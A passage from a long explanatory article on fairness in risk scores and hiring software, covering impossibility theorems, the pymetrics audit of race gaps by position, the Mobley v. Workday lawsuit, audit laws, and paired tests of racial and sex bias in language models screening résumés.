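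The lender can close the gap in false positive rates only by making more errors elsewhere. To lower group A's rate to 5% while keeping its PPV at 80%, the lender would have to let the group's FNR rise to 80%, approving 400 of the 500 defaulters. Chouldechova calculated that the same approach would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants in the COMPAS data to around 70%. Alternatively, the lender could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% by refusing another 120 of its reliable borrowers, which would not help group A. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identifies cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

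Chouldechova leans towards letting the PPVs differ, at least in some cases. Even a small difference makes many more combinations of error rates possible, and an organisation can create one by using a separate cut-off for each group, though the law may not permit this. Chouldechova points out that if a high-risk label lengthens a sentence, defendants who are not rearrested will serve more extra time on average in one group than in the other, and the difference is the added time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label added a year, the 21-point gap in COMPAS would mean that Black defendants who were not rearrested served about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts.

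### A theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no cut-off. They required a score to be calibrated in the stricter sense within each group. They also required the average score to be the same in both groups among people who will have the outcome, and among people who will not. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

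A few lines of algebra show why. Let y be the average score of people who will have the outcome and x the average score of those who will not. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, so:

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p(1 + x − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when 1 + x − y is zero. Then x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction.

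Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions but do not guarantee it. A lender could always meet them by giving every applicant the same score, equal to the shared default rate, but that score would be useless for choosing among applicants.

Accepting approximate equality only partly avoids the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score that nearly meets all the conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions. The size of the remaining conflict depends on how far apart the base rates are. If group B's default rate in the lending example were 45% instead of 20%, its false positive rate would be 16.4%, compared with 20% for group A, a gap many people might accept.

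The algebra applies equally to software and to a judge or loan officer who sorts people into higher and lower risk.

### Does a gap make a score unfair?

Many scholars have concluded that no score can be neutral in effect. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson wrote in 2019 that "Race neutrality is not attainable". On this view, anyone who picks a measure of fairness makes a value judgement about which complaint matters most.

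The principle of treating like cases alike does not settle which measure of fairness to use. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it could mean giving the same score to people who will behave the same way, which favours equal error rates, or ensuring that people with the same score carry the same risk, which favours calibration. How a score is used also matters. If judges used COMPAS to decide who gets helpful services, the extra false positives among Black defendants would benefit them, and few people would object on their behalf.

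In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden disputes the inference that an algorithm is unfair because statistical measures differ between groups. Hedden examines eleven proposed criteria and argues that only calibration within groups may be a requirement of fairness. The argument rests on an imaginary case in which each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly sent to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The coins then land heads exactly as often as their labels predict. The room has no effect on the prediction, and no other method could do better.

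| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm violates every criterion except calibration, even though the base rates are equal. This happens because room B has more coins whose chance of heads is close to 0.5, which are harder to predict. Hedden reasons that since the algorithm is plainly fair to people in both rooms, none of the violated criteria can be necessary for fairness. The same kind of result can arise with real borrowers and any well-calibrated model, if the borrowers are assigned to rooms at random.

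Hedden's critics mostly accept the arithmetic but question how much it proves. In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) object that each coin's label describes that coin, whereas real systems usually judge a person from data about similar people. A criterion that is unnecessary for the coins may still be necessary for those predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument by David Grant that makes this worry concrete. A poor person who would repay a loan often lacks the features that predict repayment, such as an address in a prosperous area. This makes it harder for them to prove reliable than for an equally reliable rich person, whereas being in room B does not put anyone at that disadvantage.

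Other critics attack calibration, the one criterion Hedden keeps. Its supporters often argue that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that every person belongs to many groups, and that a score calibrated for one division of the population can be badly miscalibrated for another. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group, because with any other predictor one could define a group made up of the people it gets wrong. COMPAS scores, for example, were roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Calibration by race therefore does not guarantee that a high score means the same for a Black woman as for a white man. The chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* goes further and argues that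 fairness does not require calibration, since people do not regard every lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias.

Hedden's example establishes that a gap in error rates is not unfair by definition, but Hedden does not present it as a defence of COMPAS. Race, unlike a room number, influences the features used in a prediction, and Hedden allows that a gap may be evidence of some other unfairness, such as reliance on proxies. In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found that among defendants who were not arrested again, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

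Hedden separates predictions from the decisions people base on them, and does not claim that a fair prediction has neutral effects. On this account, much of the possible unfairness lies in those decisions or in the society that produced the data. A value judgement is still needed, but the model's users make it instead of building it into the model. Hedden suggests remedies that include different cut-offs for different groups, criminal justice reform and changes to the tax system.

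### When the base rates are wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that recorded outcomes are accurate. COMPAS is meant to predict crime, but researchers can check it only against arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of offenders from one group than from another, the recorded base rates will differ even if the groups behave identically.

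Suppose, for instance, that 400 out of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups. Police arrest 300 of the reoffenders in the first group and 200 in the second, so the recorded base rates are 30% and 20%. A model trained on these records could be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still give higher scores to the first group, whose members are no more likely to reoffend. Error rates would also mislead, because a reoffender who escaped arrest is counted as harmless, and flagging that person is counted as a false positive. Of the measures discussed here, only selection rates do not depend on the recorded outcome. The health software that predicted cost instead of illness had the same defect. It passed a calibration test on cost but concealed a large gap in health.

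No one can tell from the Broward County data how much of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from behaviour and how much from policing. The impossibility results hold either way, because they apply to whatever outcome the records contain. But a gap that follows inevitably from the recorded base rates may still be unjust if those rates result from discrimination.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

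The theorems rule out perfect equality on several measures at once, but the gap in a particular model may still be larger than it has to be. Accuracy depends only on the total number of mistakes, not on who is affected by them, so two equally accurate models can treat groups quite differently.

Suppose the lender tries a second model that replaces some of the credit history with rent payment records, which are more informative about group A and less informative about group B.

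| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Loans approved, out of 2,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Defaulters approved | 140 | 140 |
| Reliable borrowers refused | 140 | 140 |
| Selection rates, A and B | 50% and 80% | 55% and 75% |
| Impact ratio | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Reliable borrowers refused, A and B | 100 and 40 | 60 and 80 |
| PPV, A and B | 80% and 80% | 87% and 68% |

If all the loans are the same size, the lender has no business reason to prefer either model. The second has a higher impact ratio and nearly equal false positive rates (12% and 10%). This makes it a less discriminatory alternative, a term from American disparate impact law for another model or rule that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Under that law, an organisation that has justified a rule can still lose its case if it passed up such an alternative. The second model benefits group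 A, but it refuses forty more reliable borrowers in group B, and its flags are no longer equally trustworthy in the two groups.

To search for an alternative, a developer first decides how much accuracy the organisation is willing to lose. The developer then trains many candidate models with different inputs or settings, or with a training objective that penalises the gap between groups as well as errors. The developer tests each candidate on records of past applicants that were not used in training, measures its accuracy and the gap between groups, and chooses the model with the smallest gap among those that are accurate enough. That model must then pass a further check on fresh data, because the best of several hundred models may owe its result partly to luck.

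A Rashomon set is the collection of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. It is named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Dai and Xiao (2025) report in *Embracing Contradiction* that recent algorithms can list such models in minutes for some simple types, including decision trees.

Dai and Xiao's review of the evidence suggests that the trade-offs are often small. In a study of 18 real-world datasets, Bell and colleagues found many models that came close to equality on several conflicting measures once they allowed small gaps. On several public-policy tasks, Rodolfa and colleagues adjusted models to find people in need at similar rates across groups, and the share of flagged people who were correctly flagged hardly fell. Hardt and colleagues had earlier shown that adjusting decisions after a model has produced its scores can equalise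 error rates with negligible loss of accuracy. Dai and Xiao argue for pursuing conflicting measures together, so they have an interest in encouraging results, but the studies they cite cover a range of data and methods.

Dai and Xiao cite a proof by Zhao and Gordon that when a model has equal selection rates, meaning it flags the same share of both groups, the groups' overall error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. For example, suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B would default on a loan. If the lender flags 35% of each group, it must be wrong about at least 15% of each.

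In the lending example, the base rates differ by 30 points, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 30 points in any model with equal selection rates. The first model's error rates were 20% in group A and 8% in group B, and the second model's were 17% and 11%. Both pairs add up to 28, so neither model could have had equal selection rates. Equalizing the rates may add few errors here, since the minimum is only two points higher. But a lender that could predict every default would go from no errors to an average error rate of at least 15% across the two groups.

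## Hiring tools in use: what recorded decisions show

All of these measures require a record of who applied, which group they belonged to and what the software decided. Companies that sell hiring software rarely let outsiders see such records, but pymetrics, whose software assesses applicants by how they play online games, gave researchers access. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, about half of which had annual revenues above $5 billion. Under the data contract, pymetrics could remove confidential information before publication but could not change or block the findings.

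### From a game to a recommendation

An employer using pymetrics first chooses at least 50 people who already do the job. Pymetrics has 16 games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, speed of thinking, trust and planning. It trains a model to distinguish how the chosen employees play from how random people in its database play. The target variable is therefore resemblance to current staff, and Amazon's abandoned tool may have worked the same way. Job performance affects the target only if the employer chose those employees for their performance.

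Each applicant plays 12 or 16 of the games. The model turns the results into a score between 0 and 1 and recommends applicants who score above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. The employer then decides whom to interview.

Bommasani and colleagues count "do not recommend" as a rejection. This is a reasonable assumption, because the average position drew 2,404 applications, far more than recruiters could read. But the researchers do not know how hiring managers used the recommendations, and some employers saw more detailed grades than yes or no. The researchers also cite research on smaller applicant pools, where candidates ranked in the bottom half by software still made the shortlist 18–31% of the time.

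### A ratio that passes overall and fails job by job

Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.525 ÷ 0.583 = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had published similar results in 2023, reporting no gap between groups large enough to prompt scrutiny under US law.

That ratio mixes jobs that have nothing to do with each other, whereas US guidelines assess each job separately. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a finance job, and the software recommends 40 and 60 of them, for a ratio of 0.67. Another 100 of each apply for a warehouse job, and it recommends 64 and 56. Over both jobs it has recommended 104 Black applicants and 116 white ones, and the ratio is 0.90. The warehouse figures do nothing for the Black applicants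 who wanted to work in finance. (Pooling can also mislead in the other direction, as it did with the Berkeley admissions figures.)

Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to be explained by chance. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

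| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| The same, after correction for multiple tests | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the row above | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

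The correction is necessary because hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms. At the usual threshold, luck alone produces a statistically significant gap in a given direction about once in 40 tests. Across 772 positions, that would be about 19 gaps disadvantaging Black applicants, even if the software treated everyone alike. Requiring a ratio below 0.8 removes some of these false alarms, while comparing each group with whichever group did best adds a few.

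The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which starts from each position's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each. With 100 positions, the limit is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value, 0.001 for the second smallest and 0.005 for the tenth. The gap with the largest p-value below its limit counts as real, and so do all gaps with smaller p-values. On average, no more than 5% of the gaps counted as real are false alarms.

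The 54 positions that dropped out after the correction also had ratios below 0.8, so the correction does not clear them. Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in practice, because a regulator can choose to investigate individual employers.

The 82 remaining positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. That share is much larger than these positions' 10.6% share of all positions, partly because a gap is easier to establish where many people apply. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed, or about 29 in every 100. The corresponding shortfall for Asian applicants was 29,320 applications.

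Gaps by sex alone were rare, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one. But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because dividing people by both race and sex creates more groups, which tends to raise the highest rate among them.

These figures all come from the 40.2% of applicants who stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the problem, since many positions had too few of these applicants to test. But if people who disclose their race tend to score differently from those who don't, the ratios could be too high or too low. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave no country, so the US law used as the standard probably doesn't cover some of the jobs.

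### Why the games may separate applicants by race

The models never received a name, race or sex. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed in an interview with Smith (2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*) that some of the behaviour the games pick up acts as a proxy for race. One game measures willingness to take risks by having people pop balloons, and a friend had told her that caution looks very different in someone living at the poverty line. Bana also suspected that the employees who served as examples were not a diverse group. She stressed that the study has no evidence on causes.

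The gaps are more surprising because pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds. Outside researchers paid by the company inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they cannot explain why so many still failed. One possibility is that a model passes on the sample used to check it but fails on the actual applicants, who may be quite different.

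Whether the gaps were unlawful depends partly on how closely the games relate to the job. The researchers had no information on how well anyone performed after being hired. They could not say whether the games identify good workers, or whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory alternative at similar cost.

### Rejection by every employer

When many employers buy hiring tools from one vendor, an applicant may fail with all of them for the same reason. Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when someone gets "do not recommend" for every position they apply for. This happened to 10% of people who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so that 4% is about 21 people.

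Some people will be rejected everywhere they apply even if the decisions are unrelated. If every position rejected half its applicants at random, about 6% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and 0.1% of those who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. The researchers calculated a more exact baseline from each position's own rejection rate. For three firms, for example, the baseline is how often three randomly chosen people would all be rejected if each applied to a different firm. The researchers compared this with how often a single person was rejected by all three. The actual rate was higher than the baseline for every number of applications they examined.

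The most obvious cause, being assessed twice by the same model, is rare. Employers shared 42 of the models, and each gives the same applicant the same score every time, but very few people applied to two employers using the same model. More often, different models used the same data about an applicant. Results from the 12 standard games stay on file for 330 days and are reused for new applications in that time, so one poor performance may affect most of a year's job search.

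The researchers compared the pymetrics results with an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies that were not relying on a single screening system. Rejection by every employer an applicant tried was about as common as chance would predict, whereas in the pymetrics data it was more common than chance. The absolute rate was still far higher than at pymetrics, at 28.9% for four applications, because the employers in the experiment called back only about a quarter of applicants.

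Sharing a vendor may not have caused this excess. The invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Recruiters with no connection to each other will still turn down the same weak candidate, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the pymetrics applicants were. The comparison would be more convincing with real applicants on both sides.

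The researchers also tested whether people could get a recommendation by applying more widely. Because a model always produces the same result from the same data, pymetrics could run people's old game results through models for jobs they had never applied for. It did this for 939 people and 495 models, and every person received at least 52 recommendations.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also drew at random from a narrower set of models for each person, those that had assessed other applicants to the same jobs. This set averaged 145 models, compared with the average of 1.23 that each person had really faced. A person had to apply to 25 of them to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. Passing only means that a recruiter may look at the application.

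### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit against Workday concerns who is legally responsible for software recommendations like those in the pymetrics study. Many large employers use Workday's software to receive and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, brought the case in 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through the software since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

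Workday argued that a software vendor is not an employer and that employment discrimination laws do not cover it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument on 12 July 2024 in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and drops everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. Mobley, the plaintiff, alleged that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

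At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to unsuspecting employers. Workday's lawyer agreed that the employers would have to know about the screening before anyone could accuse them of intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable for that discrimination unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

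Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, because Mobley had alleged no facts pointing to intent. She also rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, since it does not seek out workers for employers. She let the disparate impact claims proceed. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible case, so the ruling is not evidence that Workday's software is biased.

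Mobley's complaint also alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics assessments. Workday told the court that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' AI. Bommasani and colleagues did not study Workday, so their results cannot settle this dispute.

On 16 May 2025, Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of a group. She explained in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that the immediate effect was to let other applicants aged 40 or over learn of the case and join it. After both sides had exchanged evidence, Workday could ask her to break up the group, and she would then review the question more closely.

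Mobley and several new plaintiffs later added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. In March 2026, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects applicants as well as employees, the trade publication HR Dive reported. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes her next ruling, on 22 June. Lin allowed the California claims because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed one plaintiff's disability claim, which alleges that software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age discrimination ruling immediately,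 according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026 the company asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of much larger groups over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which quotes the two filings and cites a Reuters report, sets out the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs described the same silence and rejections from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not.

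If that is right, a long run of rejections like Mobley's is weaker evidence about the software. There could still be a gap between age groups among the applicants it did score. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the two sides exchanged does not include it. Without applicants' ages, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for those over forty, so the central claim in the case remains untested. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

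### Laws that require audits and disclosure

New York City has tried to make such ratios public without waiting for a lawsuit. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. Mayuga (2025), commissioner of the city department that enforces it, told the city council that employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an independent auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must post a summary online and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law sets no minimum ratio for a tool.

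The law applies only if the tool replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, for instance because the employer gives its output more weight than anything else. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets this test. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may use no such tool or may have decided that theirs does not count, and an outsider cannot tell which.

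In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its law on hiring tools, from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". The city department responsible relied mainly on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. According to DLA Piper, the department has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised to handle complaints better.

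Even with better enforcement, a pooled ratio could still hide adverse impact in individual positions, as it did in the pymetrics data. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers, and that the guidance's worked example appears to merge all of it into one calculation. A vendor in pymetrics' position could then publish a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants without mentioning the 82 positions with an adverse impact on them.

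Under Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, an employer facing a discrimination complaint cannot use the involvement of an automated tool as a defence, the law firm Shipman & Goodwin explains in *Connecticut’s AI Responsibility and Transparency Act*. Employers must also tell applicants and staff when such a tool plays a substantial part in a decision about them. Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill on 27 May 2026, as Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* reports, and it takes effect in stages from 1 October 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, the law does not require employers to assess the risks of the tools they use.

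## Language models that screen résumés: what paired tests show

The pymetrics records show that some groups passed less often than others, but not whether a particular applicant would have passed under a different name. Researchers can examine that question with a paired test, in which they submit two applications that differ only in a cue to race, sex or class and compare the decisions. Any consistent difference must come from the cue.

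Researchers developed paired tests to study human decision-makers. They now also use them on general-purpose language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An employer can give such a model a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant.

### What human employers do

In the best-known paired test in hiring, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Some had white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg, and others had Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal. The white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks, about 9.7% compared with 6.5%. According to *Testing discrimination in practice*, a white-sounding name helped as much as eight extra years of experience.

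Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger version, with about 83,000 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs. This is the experiment that Bommasani and colleagues compared with the pymetrics results. Each job normally received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. That 2.1-point gap is roughly one lost contact for every 48 applications from Black-named applicants. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. Men and women did equally well on average because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

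The impact ratio here is 0.230 ÷ 0.251 = 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule for disparate impact. But a paired test is meant to detect disparate treatment, and Kline and colleagues point out that an employer who lets an applicant's perceived race influence the decision has at least nominally violated the Civil Rights Act.

Critics of the method object that a name may also suggest social class or be unfamiliar. The follow-up paper *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) compared the 76 first names in the experiment and found that race and sex explained nearly all of the variation in contact rates. If employers had mainly been reacting to a name's rarity or class associations, contact rates should have varied noticeably among names of the same race and sex. This supports using names to test human employers, though language models might respond to names differently.

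### Fourteen models and one yes-or-no question

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly*, applied the same design to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs and wrote four Black–white pairs of candidates for each, making 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and their names came from the lists used in the human experiments. Each model received the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date, but no description of the work, followed by one candidate's profile. It then had to say "yes" or "no" to giving the candidate a phone interview. A second test used 48,048 pairs in which the candidates differed by sex.

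| Model | Callback rate in the race test | Race favoured, in points | Sex favoured, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | Black, 0.14* | Men, 0.11* |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | Black, 0.16* | Women, 0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | Black, 0.16* | Women, 0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | Black, 0.35* | Women, 5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | Black, 0.37 | Women, 0.03* |
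| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | Black, 0.40 | Not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |

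\* Not statistically significant.

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in May 2023, was the only model from before 2024. It was the only one that significantly favoured white names and the only one that significantly favoured men. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 later models tested for a gap by sex favoured women. The smallest gaps are doubtful because the race results for Gemini and Grok and the sex result for Gemma are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

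GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is almost exactly the same size as the 2.1-point gap published for the human experiment. Gao and colleagues call it larger because they use a figure of 1.6 points for that experiment. The human employers, however, contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91%. It rejected roughly 8% of white-named candidates and 10% of Black-named ones, so a Black-named candidate was about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

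Only one gap in the table fails the four-fifths rule. Claude 3 Haiku approved about 28% of women and 22% of men, an impact ratio of about 0.79.

### Why only split decisions count

Most of the pairs in such a test reveal nothing about race. If both candidates get a "yes", or both get a "no", the pair leaves the gap between the groups unchanged. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 of its 24,024 pairs. In 953 of them only the white-named candidate got a callback, and in 443 only the Black-named candidate did:

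(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12%

If race made no difference, each split decision would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. The researchers used McNemar's test to judge whether the actual split was too lopsided for chance. With b and c as the two kinds of split decision, it calculates:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty. GPT-3.5-turbo's value is 186. GPT-5.4-mini's is 0.6, based on 871 splits favouring the white name and 904 favouring the Black name.

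GPT-5.4-mini had more split decisions than GPT-3.5-turbo. Its answer differed when the name changed in 7% of pairs, but about equally often in each direction. A model with no racial gap can still treat two equally qualified people differently for no job-related reason. Some of these splits may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently the second time, even at the setting meant to prevent this.

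Split decisions are also why there are so many pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on GPT-3.5-turbo's gap would have been about 1.5 points either way, too wide to detect most of the gaps in the table.

### One early model, and an untested explanation

Tests of 13 models from eight companies provide fairly broad evidence that newer models no longer favour white names, but the evidence that older models did comes from only one model. Other tests suggest that some early models already favoured women, in which case GPT's treatment of the sexes did not simply reverse between 2023 and 2024. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested seven models, nearly all released in 2023, on 120 real résumés with the names or pronouns changed. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. *Measuring Gender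 and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a GPT model favoured Black and white women but marked down Black men.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves, first shifted models from favouring white names to favouring Black names, then brought them closer to neutrality as the techniques matured. OpenAI's models fit this account. They went from favouring white names by 2.12 points to favouring Black names by 0.61 points, and then to no significant gap. The race and sex gaps also tend to move together, as they would if one kind of training affected both.

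Nobody has tested the explanation by comparing the same models before and after post-training. GPT-3.5 was already trained on human feedback, so having that training cannot alone explain why its successors differ from it, although the content of the training may have changed. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names, which counts against a general drift towards neutrality.

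The test is also narrower than real use. Names were the only cue. Several of the models were smaller and cheaper than their makers' best ones, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the newer OpenAI models. An employer who leaves it on, or who supplies a full job description, might get different results.

### Tests in which white or male candidates do better

In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested a different way of screening, using three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. They ranked résumés by how close their numbers were to those of the job description. White-associated names were favoured in 85% of comparisons and women's names in 11%, and Black men's names did worst. These percentages don't show how large the advantage was.

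Wilson, Sim and colleagues repeated the procedure in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), using résumés that signalled race through both names and membership of student and ethnic associations. When white and Black men competed for well-paid jobs, white men made up 83.5% of the top tenth on average, compared with about half under equal treatment.

This result need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' findings. An embedding model only measures how similar two texts are. Training a chatbot to avoid prejudiced answers may not change which names are close to which jobs in an embedding.

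In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) changed the job advert instead of the résumé. They asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The prompt stated the candidate's sex or race outright and gave no other background. In the race tests, half the adverts stressed equal opportunity and half used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit".

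| Average score | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive advert | 7.16 | 8.45 | 8.26 | 8.38 |
| "Cultural fit" advert | 6.16 | 6.25 | 6.69 | 6.41 |

White candidates had the lowest average score under both kinds of advert. When the advert stressed cultural fit instead of inclusion, non-white candidates' scores fell by 1.6 to 2.2 points and white candidates' scores fell by 1.0. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for non-white candidates, but the larger falls mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive wording had created. The exception was Mistral, which scored non-white candidates 1.27 points below white candidates when the advert stressed cultural fit.

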